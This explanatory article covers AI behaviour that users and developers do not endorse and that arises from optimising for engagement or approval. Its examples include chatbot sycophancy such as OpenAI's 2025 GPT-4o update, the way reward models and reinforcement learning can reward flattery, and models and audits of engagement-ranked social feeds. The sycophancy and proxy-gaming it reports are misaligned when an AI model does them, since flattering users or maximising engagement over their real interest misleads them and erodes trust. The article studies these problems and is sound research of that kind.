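# Unendorsed AI behaviour that comes from optimising for engagement or user approval

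## What counts as behaviour nobody endorses, and how it gets trained

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A video app logs which clips viewers finish, a chatbot company logs which answers earn a thumbs-up, and engineers adjust the system to get more of those reactions. This training can leave a system with lasting habits that its users, on reflection, do not want and its developer did not intend. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI had begun to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later said that this may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

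An AI system's behaviour is unendorsed if it recurs, users reject it on reflection, and the developer's stated aims rule it out. Each of these conditions needs its own kind of evidence.

### Evidence that it recurs and that users reject it

A count over many conversations can establish that a behaviour is habitual, which a single screenshot cannot do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked it for personal guidance. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships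 and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate for spirituality is about four times the overall rate, which suggests a disposition rather than isolated mistakes, though the figures are only as reliable as the classifier.

It is harder to show that people reject a behaviour on reflection, because the data companies hold in bulk are engagement signals, which record what users do, such as clicks, viewing time, replies, continued conversation and return visits. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that researchers often conflate behaviour, preference and value. Someone can watch clips until two in the morning (behaviour), want the next clip at every step (an impulsive preference), and still think the next morning that the night was wasted. In economics, a revealed preference is what a person's actions suggest they want, and a stated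 preference is what they say they want when asked. Lerman recommends asking people about their reflective preferences through in-app surveys, structured prompts and exercises that give them time to deliberate.

Asking people what they want can also mislead. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) consider a user who probably has an eating disorder and has asked to see dieting videos. They ask whether a platform may, or even must, override that request if research shows that such videos harm people with the condition. The user may later disown the stated preference. The best evidence therefore comes from people who know what the system did to them and have had time to think about it, and a rating given in the moment is weaker. Some hold that what people keep choosing is a better guide to what they want, a dispute that returns in the discussion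 of why the behaviour lasts.

### What the developers say they want

For chatbots, the developer's part of the test is the easiest to check, since two leading companies have published long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the facts in an answer must not change with the way the user phrases the question, and the model should act as "a firm sounding board" when users ask for a critique of their work. In one example, a user submits a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable count. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model warmly praises the vivid details and never mentions the syllables.

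OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. This one sits at "user" level, so a user or an outside developer can switch it off, but only by an explicit instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that defaults of this kind should not change unnoticed with the mood of a conversation. Flattery is therefore something both the user and OpenAI have endorsed when the user asks for nothing but praise, but it breaks the rule when nobody has asked for it.

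OpenAI's wording on engagement is looser. Under one rule, which users cannot override, the model must not form relationships that undermine a person's capacity or desire for human company. Under another, headed "No other objectives", it must not pursue revenue or sales of upgrades for OpenAI. The October 2025 text of that second rule does not mention time spent in the product, but in March 2026 OpenAI described the rule as a commitment to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone must still decide which time is beneficial. OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026, chiefly to add guidance about teenagers. The entries for these revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on sycophancy or revenue, though the August revision clarifies how models should handle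 false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic's counterpart explains more of its reasoning. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to avoid sycophancy, and to avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance" where this does not serve the person's real interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", which is close to the definition above. For example, a programmer who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and then it is fine for Claude to just supply it. This may not be so if the programmer has said that they want to get better at coding. Askell and colleagues also criticise media and apps built to maximise engagement, which can serve people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they get value from it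 and not because they feel compelled to.

Such documents show what a company has publicly committed to, which is enough to rule out the defence that a flattering model was working as intended. OpenAI itself says that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. The documents do not show how the models behave, and both companies concede that their models fall short of the text. The documents can also change. When training teaches a model something contrary to the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as "a serious bug", but says it may close the gap by changing either the behaviour or the document. A fair test therefore compares a behaviour with the version in force at the time.

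A sceptic can also reply that a company's real aims lie in what it measures, not in what it says. OpenAI has been fairly open about this. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it does not aim to hold users' attention and cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But return visits are also a measure of engagement, and usefulness is not the only thing that raises them. In a 2026 experiment summarised in Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, people trusted sycophantic answers more and said they were more likely to come back for similar questions.

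For social media feeds, evidence about a company's aims has to come from what it has said or written, such as announcements, executives' statements or internal papers. Courts and regulators are now considering whether some companies intended people to use their feeds compulsively.

### Neighbouring cases that fall outside

A one-off error can annoy users and embarrass the developer without being a habit. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 model spent thinking on two settings and, by accident, on a third, called Extended. OpenAI recorded that it restored the Extended setting on 4 February, which ended the problem. Training had not rewarded the mistake, so the model had no learned tendency to repeat it.

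Features that a company wants but users dislike also don't count as unendorsed behaviour. For example, OpenAI moves paying subscribers to a smaller model when they reach their usage limit on a large one. Some subscribers may resent this, but OpenAI chose the arrangement and announced it. People who object can complain, push for regulation or leave. When behaviour is unendorsed, the developer should want to remove it too, judging by its own stated aims.

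Even when a behaviour fits the description, its cause can be uncertain. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing", with "You'll never believe…" among its examples. Such phrasing invites another message and so would lengthen conversations, which makes training on engagement a plausible cause. But OpenAI did not say what caused it, and a model could also have picked it up from headlines in its training text. Deciding between these explanations requires knowledge of how such systems learn.

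### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system selects and orders content for each user, often without the user having typed any query. In engagement-based ranking it does so by predicting actions. The system starts from a pool of eligible posts. For each post, a model trained on records of past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The company has given every action a weight, a number expressing how much it wants that action. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results, and puts the post with the highest total on top:

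score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A is a pleasant photograph, and Post B is a jab at a rival political camp.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.1% | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 2% | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.24 |

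Post B scores more than twice as high as post A. If 10,000 similar people saw both, A would get about 1,000 likes and 10 replies, and B about 400 likes and 200 replies. More people would react to A, but B scores higher because of the weight on replies, and would at any reply weight above roughly 3.2.

The formula can promote arguments even if nobody at the company wanted them. A reply takes more effort than a like, so a designer could reasonably read it as a sign of a worthwhile conversation. But the formula doesn't account for why someone replied, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. The ranking also shapes the data that engineers use for the next round of training. Lerman describes this as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the algorithm learns from the data, its output determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour.

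In real feeds, engagement is an imperfect proxy for revenue. Subscription services need to keep customers, and Stray and colleagues note that current recommender designs handle such long-term outcomes poorly. On services funded by advertising, one recommender often picks the content and another, with a different objective, picks the advertisements. Stray and colleagues also warn that a recommender's effects are difficult to separate from those of people's own choices about what to post and share, so an unpleasant feed does not by itself prove that the ranking formula is bad.

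### How companies tune a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to continue text, and developers usually train it further on examples of good answers. Before they optimise it against a reward, the model has a base policy, which assigns a probability to each answer it might give to a question.

The developer then collects approval signals, which are judgements on outputs. Paid raters or users choose between two answers, or users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Since people can't judge all the millions of answers that training will generate, engineers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual method for paired choices, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. For a gap of d, the probability is 1/(1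 + e^−d), so equal scores mean an even chance and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. This cycle repeats many times, commonly with a penalty for straying far from the base policy. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process pushes answers towards higher scores, and more rounds or a weaker penalty increase it. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn that preference too, and the chatbot then gets a small bonus for agreement in every round.

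Before release, the company tries the candidate on prepared test questions and often in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Staff compare the two groups on measures such as ratings, messages sent or return visits. A company that tests ten candidates and ships the one with the most return visits has optimised for return visits, even if it didn't train any of them on that measure.

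### The common pattern

A computer cannot directly measure what the developers of feeds and chatbots want, such as users being better off, so engineers optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Stray and colleagues point out that if a recommender should not optimise for engagement, somebody has to say what it should optimise for instead. The usual proxies are reasonable, because people mostly click on things that interest them and rate good answers above bad ones.

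The trouble starts when the system pushes the proxy past the point where the real aim stops rising with it. Suppose an answer can contain from 0 to 5 units of agreement with the user, and each unit raises the user's approval by 3 points. Real usefulness follows 4a − a², where a is the amount of agreement. A little agreement helps, because users are often right and a gentle tone keeps them reading, but a lot means endorsing their mistakes.

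| Agreement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Usefulness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

If the base policy seldom goes above 2 units, nearly every answer that raters see lies in the range where approval and usefulness rise together, so approval would look like an excellent guide to usefulness. Reinforcement learning then moves the chatbot towards 5, where approval peaks and the answers do harm. Lerman calls this kind of mismatch "functional, not intended": the system raises the signal, as its designers built it to do. The numbers here are made up, and real curves may bend much later or hardly at all. But developers cannot tell where the bend is from data gathered before reinforcement learning, because the system had not yet produced the answers that would reveal it.

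## Why clicks and viewing time misreport what users want

*Agentic AI* (2026) says that social media and video platforms rely mainly on engagement signals to infer what people want, and so treat behaviour as revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how this inference can fail. It assumes a platform that only wants its users to be happy, so greed cannot cause the failure in the model.

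They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest ate. If the guest had eaten the same amount of salad, refilling the bowl would probably have been right.

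### Two selves and one session

In the model, a user scrolls through a stream of items and has two ways of deciding whether to go on. "System 2" is the reflective self, which weighs an item against other uses of the time. "System 1" is the impulsive self, which reacts faster and simply moves on to the next item if the last one appealed to it. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants. The platform sees only the session length, meaning the number of items consumed. Four quantities determine what happens:

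- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which then carries the user on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

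A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 would choose to continue, so the user continues whether or not system 1 is active. After each item, the user remains in this phase with probability q. The expected number of items in the phase, N, therefore satisfies N = 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q). Each item has a net value of v − W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

Then system 2 has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. Let M be the expected number of these unwanted items. With probability p there is one more, followed by the same situation again, so M = p(1 + M), or M = p/(1 − p). Each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives:

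expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on a forecast of the session's total utility that accounts for its own weakness. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

### Maximum engagement, zero benefit

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The user wants ten items on average and gains half a unit from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

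| p | Unwanted items | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that moved down this table through a series of A/B tests would see sessions grow from 10 items to 15, with an increase at every test. Over the same tests, the user's benefit would fall to zero, because the five wasted items would cancel out the gain from the ten wanted ones. After one more small increase the user would give up the app, and the platform would have had no warning in its session data.

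Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, sessions are longest at the point where the user no longer benefits. This holds for any starting values at which the user gains something. As long as the user still gets some benefit, the platform can raise p a little more and lengthen the session without driving the user away.

### When longer sessions are good news

The platform could instead have improved its content. In that case p stays at zero, and v and q rise by equal amounts from the same starting values, so each item is worth more and interest lasts longer. The next table compares the two kinds of change at the same session lengths.

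| Session length | Utility if only moreishness rises | Utility if quality rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 14 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 15 | 0 | 8 |

The platform can observe only the left-hand column. Collecting more sessions would not help much, because swapping p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths. For example, content with p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and v = 1.5 gives the user a utility of 4, and content with p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and v = 6 gives a utility of 1, but both produce the same distribution.

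Real changes probably mix the two, since a funnier clip is both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting v rise with p. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p in the example, utility climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions reach nearly 19 items. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that pursues engagement therefore also benefits its users. They also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

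Even without impulses, engagement can rise while utility falls if people take longer to get what they came for, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, raising q to 0.95 and cutting v to 1.2 doubles the session to 20 items but lowers utility from 5 to 4.

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models an extreme case of this possibility, in which a perfectly rational user wants information to make a decision. In its example, the user must choose between two options, gains 1 for the right choice, loses 1 for the wrong one, and also loses some value with every moment of delay. It would be best for the user to wait for a hint that is right 73% of the time, which gives an expected benefit of 0.24. The platform gets more engagement by offering a rarer hint that is right 92% of the time. The user still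 finds it just worth waiting, but waits more than three times as long for a benefit of only 0.02. By making hints even rarer and more accurate, the platform can reduce the benefit to zero. This result assumes that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and controls everything the user learns, and the user can keep some of the benefit if the platform has fewer kinds of signal to choose from. But it offers a rival explanation of why people spend hours on services they rate poorly. If that explanation is right, tools for self-control would do little to help them.

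### What could tell the cases apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms also use other evidence, such as satisfaction surveys. If versions of a feed that raise engagement also lower reported satisfaction, the content is probably more like chips than salad. Comparing long and short sessions on one version is less reliable. In the worked example with p = 5/6, the average session is worth nothing, but sessions of 30 items are worth about 1.2 on average, because a session that long usually means system 2 stayed interested. It also helps to track how many people open the app, because if that number falls while sessions get longer, moreishness may be driving people away.

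A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the model they want 1/(1 − q) items and consume p/(1 − p) more, so the overrun directly measures moreishness. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) tracked 21 people's phone use for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual use predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (standardised coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in one statistical model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app, which fits a higher W. The sample was small and mostly undergraduates. The gap was also self-reported, so someone who felt bad about a session may have exaggerated how far it overran.

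Platforms log much more than session length, but the extra signals help only if the ranking formula uses them to distinguish impulsive reactions from considered ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) shows that the usual formula, a weighted sum of predicted reactions, cannot do this because enough impulsive reactions can always make up for a lack of considered ones.

### What the model assumes away

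Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, so utility never falls below zero in their model. But Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found in *Digital Addiction* (2021) that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the worked example, a user who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 expects a gain of 1, opens the app and loses 4. Such a user would keep coming back past the point where the model predicts they would quit, and the platform would record sessions of 19 items. Maximising engagement can therefore leave these users with negative utility, not just zero.

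The model also ignores habit, since today's session does not make tomorrow's more likely. Allcott and colleagues found evidence that people form habits and pay too little attention to this. *Digital addiction*, their policy brief for the Brookings Institution, describes the underlying experiment, which they ran in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults. Letting people set limits on their future screen time cut their use substantially, which is hard to explain if they had been spending exactly as much time as they wanted. By fitting an economic model to the results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that estimate is roughly right, most use has other causes, and a platform that treated all viewing time as compulsive would be wrong about most of it.

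Kleinberg and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that the content stays the same while people use it. They treat a suggested break as an item with little appeal to system 1, which gives system 2 a chance to leave. But a real feed also learns from how users respond to the break. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% in the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the clips had stopped. Luo and colleagues explain that the feed had been showing some of these users fewer celebrity videos than they would watch. Their response to the reminders revealed this, and the algorithm then served them more. Luo and colleagues describe the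 change both as a better match to users' tastes and as a reinforcement of the loops that the campaign was meant to weaken, and viewing data can't show which description is right.

Finally, the basic model describes when people stop and takes the stream of items as given. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item people pick. Each item has an enrichment value and a temptation value, and people choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a gossip clip scores 3 and 7. Someone who gives enrichment a weight of 30% and temptation 70% scores the documentary at 3.8 and the clip at 5.8, so they watch the clip and the platform records a preference for gossip.

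Anwar and colleagues also vary what users would do if they were not on the platform. A student who is putting off revision is best served by dull recommendations or none. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening doomscrolling elsewhere is better off with content that is both good and tempting enough to keep them there. The same click can therefore mean different things depending on what it replaced, which the platform usually cannot observe.

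### Steering the algorithm by restraint

When a feed learns from behaviour, users can try to influence it by changing how they behave. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and told them different things about its algorithm. People who were told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who were told that it mainly tracked listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour to the algorithms they use in daily life, and some said that they ignore things they like to avoid being shown too many of them. A user may therefore skip a song they like, which makes behaviour an even less reliable measure of taste.

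*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when the benefits of restraint outweigh its drawbacks. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, but system 1 decides for how long. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The songs keep the person listening longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time tends to play them.

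Let a be the tempting item and b the better one, with rewards r(a) and r(b) to the user. A user who always accepts gets r(a) in every round. A user who refuses gets nothing now, but r(b) in every later round, once the algorithm has learned from the refusal. Refusing pays only if the user looks far enough ahead:

horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The horizon is roughly the number of future rounds that the user takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, a horizon of just over 2 rounds is enough for the user to steer the algorithm towards calm music. If the singer is worth 9, the user must look more than 10 rounds ahead. Users with shorter horizons accept whatever the algorithm serves. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though the user then also loses least by giving in. The threshold applies to people whose tastes are unusual for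 the platform. If enough other users share the taste, steering takes much less foresight.

Shirali finds that steering would be easier if users could send a signal that requires a little effort by design, such as a button that takes an extra click and does nothing else for them. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 9, the singer holds the listener twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of clicking takes 1 off the reward. The required horizon then drops from 10 rounds to 6.5. The click helps because users can express a dislike without giving up the item entirely.

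Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep clients talking longer by using an affirming mode that delays their progress. Clients would have to turn down such sessions to get a different mode, which may be hard for someone in distress. The model also assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies.

### Items that only a few people love

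Clicks can mislead even when people always pick what they value most, because a click records which item someone chose but not how much they valued it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) estimates how much value users can lose as a result. In its model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or does something else. Everyone moderately likes popular items, which have an average value of 1. Niche items have a small share s of fans, who value them at (1 − s)/s, or 99 if s is 1%. Everyone else values them at −1, so their average value across all users is zero. The platform does not know in advance who the fans are.

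Besbes and colleagues prove that when s is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement should never show niche items. When the platform offers two popular items, people already choose one of them about 84% of the time. Finding a fan of a niche item can therefore raise that person's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, and the platform must show the item to many people who dislike it to find one.

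They compare this policy with one that starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. It switches to popular items only when the user's choices make them seem less likely to be a fan than at the start. The outcome depends on the discount factor, which is how much the platform values the next round relative to the present one.

| Discount factor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
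| Change in engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Change in users' utility | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

A patient platform gives up about a thousandth of its engagement and raises its users' total utility by half, because the search is brief and the fans benefit from then on. A platform that optimises only for the current round gives up far more engagement for a smaller gain in utility. A team that judges its changes by short A/B tests may be closer to this second platform.

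The 53% gain should be treated with some caution, however, because nearly all of it goes to the fans. If 1% of users gain about 99 each per round, the average gain is about 1, compared with an average utility of about 1.9 when the platform shows only popular items. The other 99% of users end up slightly worse off because they also had to go through the search. The size of the gain therefore depends on assuming that the rarer the fans are, the more intensely they love the item, and on adding up utility across people. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform knew none of these values beforehand and enthusiasm varied more smoothly from person to person. Engagement and utility still conflicted when niche items appealed to few enough people, and a patient platform could again avoid most of the loss while giving up little engagement.

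## What audits and experiments on social media feeds found

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) offered two versions of the home feed. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the other listed tweets from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two to test whether engagement-based ranking gives people more of what they say they want. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

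### The Twitter audit

Between 11 and 27 February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets of their engagement-based feed. It covered the page while it worked, so nobody read the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet. Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they called a tweet political, they also judged its leaning, whether it attacked the other side, and how it affected their view of each side. For each tweet, they also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them others like it.

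Milli and colleagues needed the last question because comparing feeds can't show whether users want what the algorithm picks. Suppose the engagement-based feed is angrier than the chronological one. Users' choices of whom to follow can't explain the difference, since the chronological feed already reflects those choices. But users may prefer angry tweets and have no button for requesting them, in which case the algorithm is giving them what they want. If so, they should say yes more often to the tweets it picked. If they don't, the algorithm must be responding to something other than their deliberate choices.

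In an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the averages behind the main effects:

| Measure | Chronological | Engagement-based | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
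| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much users differed from one another on the chronological feed. Tweets from the engagement-based feed also made readers feel worse about the political side they oppose, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected this feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for how well they bring users back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

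Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so users favoured it by revealed preference. But it was barely ahead overall in their stated preferences, and behind on political tweets.

On the whole, users still wanted the political tweets that the algorithm picked, only somewhat less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, so the average equals the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers. That difference was about 52 percentage points for political tweets in the chronological feed and about 47 for those the algorithm picked.

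The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in a row, so some may have tired, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Readers can also misjudge an author's mood, but the results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the same tweets. More fundamentally, people judged each tweet just after reading it. Their answers were more deliberate than clicks, but they weren't the considered views of people who know how the feed works. The study also took only a single snapshot, so it can't show whether the bad feeling towards opponents lasted.

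### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they pooled the tweets from both feeds, scored them by that person's answers, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This simulated feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness.

Much of this improvement came about because the simulated feed had fewer tweets from the side the reader opposes, and therefore fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as on the engagement-based feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. People who deliberately choose what to see seem to choose, in part, to hear less from those they disagree with.

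The tie-breaking rule mattered because at least half of all answers were yes, so many tweets tied for the top score. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that were less hostile to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected by the engagement formula. A real platform would have more, and might find civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read.

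### Replies, haste and the platform's owner

People often react to things they don't care for, and *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a feed. In September and October 2024, the researchers recorded how important basic values such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature were to 715 American users of X. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean identical priorities and 0 no relation. But the values that the algorithm amplified among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the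 correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that ran against their values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but at that maximum weight, and with every other action counted as one like, they would supply about two thirds of the weighted total. A user who replies to argue with a post may therefore be shown more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. They had only 961 labelled actions by 149 people, so the pattern in replies is based on a few dozen cases.

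Haste could produce a similar mismatch, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self would predict. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms that learn from different kinds of choice. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but they pick friends from the "People You May Know" list fairly deliberately. The News Feed algorithm was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts from their Hindu friends. Agan and colleagues detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

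The two products differ in other ways, so Agan and colleagues also ran a laboratory test, which the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises. Participants chose among films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested that they belonged to the participant's own group or to another. Participants preferred recommendations from their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices.

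On Facebook, asking people what they want weakened favouritism towards their own race and religion, but in the Twitter audit it strengthened favouritism towards their own political side. Haste alone would not explain the political result. Milli and colleagues suggest that this political preference is partly deliberate. If so, a feed full of a user's own side can be divisive even when the user endorses it.

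Twitter's ranking in early 2023 may also have reflected factors other than engagement. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the audit's data account by account. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, the platform's new owner, Elon Musk, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 engagement-based ones. The *New York Times*, CNN and the Associated Press were among the ten most widely shown accounts in the chronological feeds but not in the engagement-based ones.

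Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, but the gain disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how accounts posted, whether they were verified and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Agitating posts and attention from Musk were both associated with greater reach. These are correlations, so they don't show how much of the extra anger in the audit came from optimising for engagement and how much from Musk's influence.

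Researchers can rule out an owner's influence by writing the ranking formula themselves. They can do this on Bluesky, a rival network with an open design. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a Bluesky experiment in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, their engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Engagement-based ranking can evidently amplify outrage without an owner's influence.

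Brady and colleagues also found that people on the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, though they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky less than people in a third group, whose feed gave extreme users less reach. Bluesky's users lean left, so the effects may differ in size on other platforms.

### What Facebook's new formula did to the people who post

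The studies so far describe how a ranking formula selects from existing posts. A formula can also change what people write, as Facebook found after it revised its ranking formula in 2018.

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents seen by Rachel Metz of CNN Business. The company quickly planned a new target for its News Feed, called "meaningful social interactions", and launched it in early 2018. The formula gave points for each kind of interaction and took account of the relationship between the people involved. Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked documents, says Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the metric as a way to favour personal connections.

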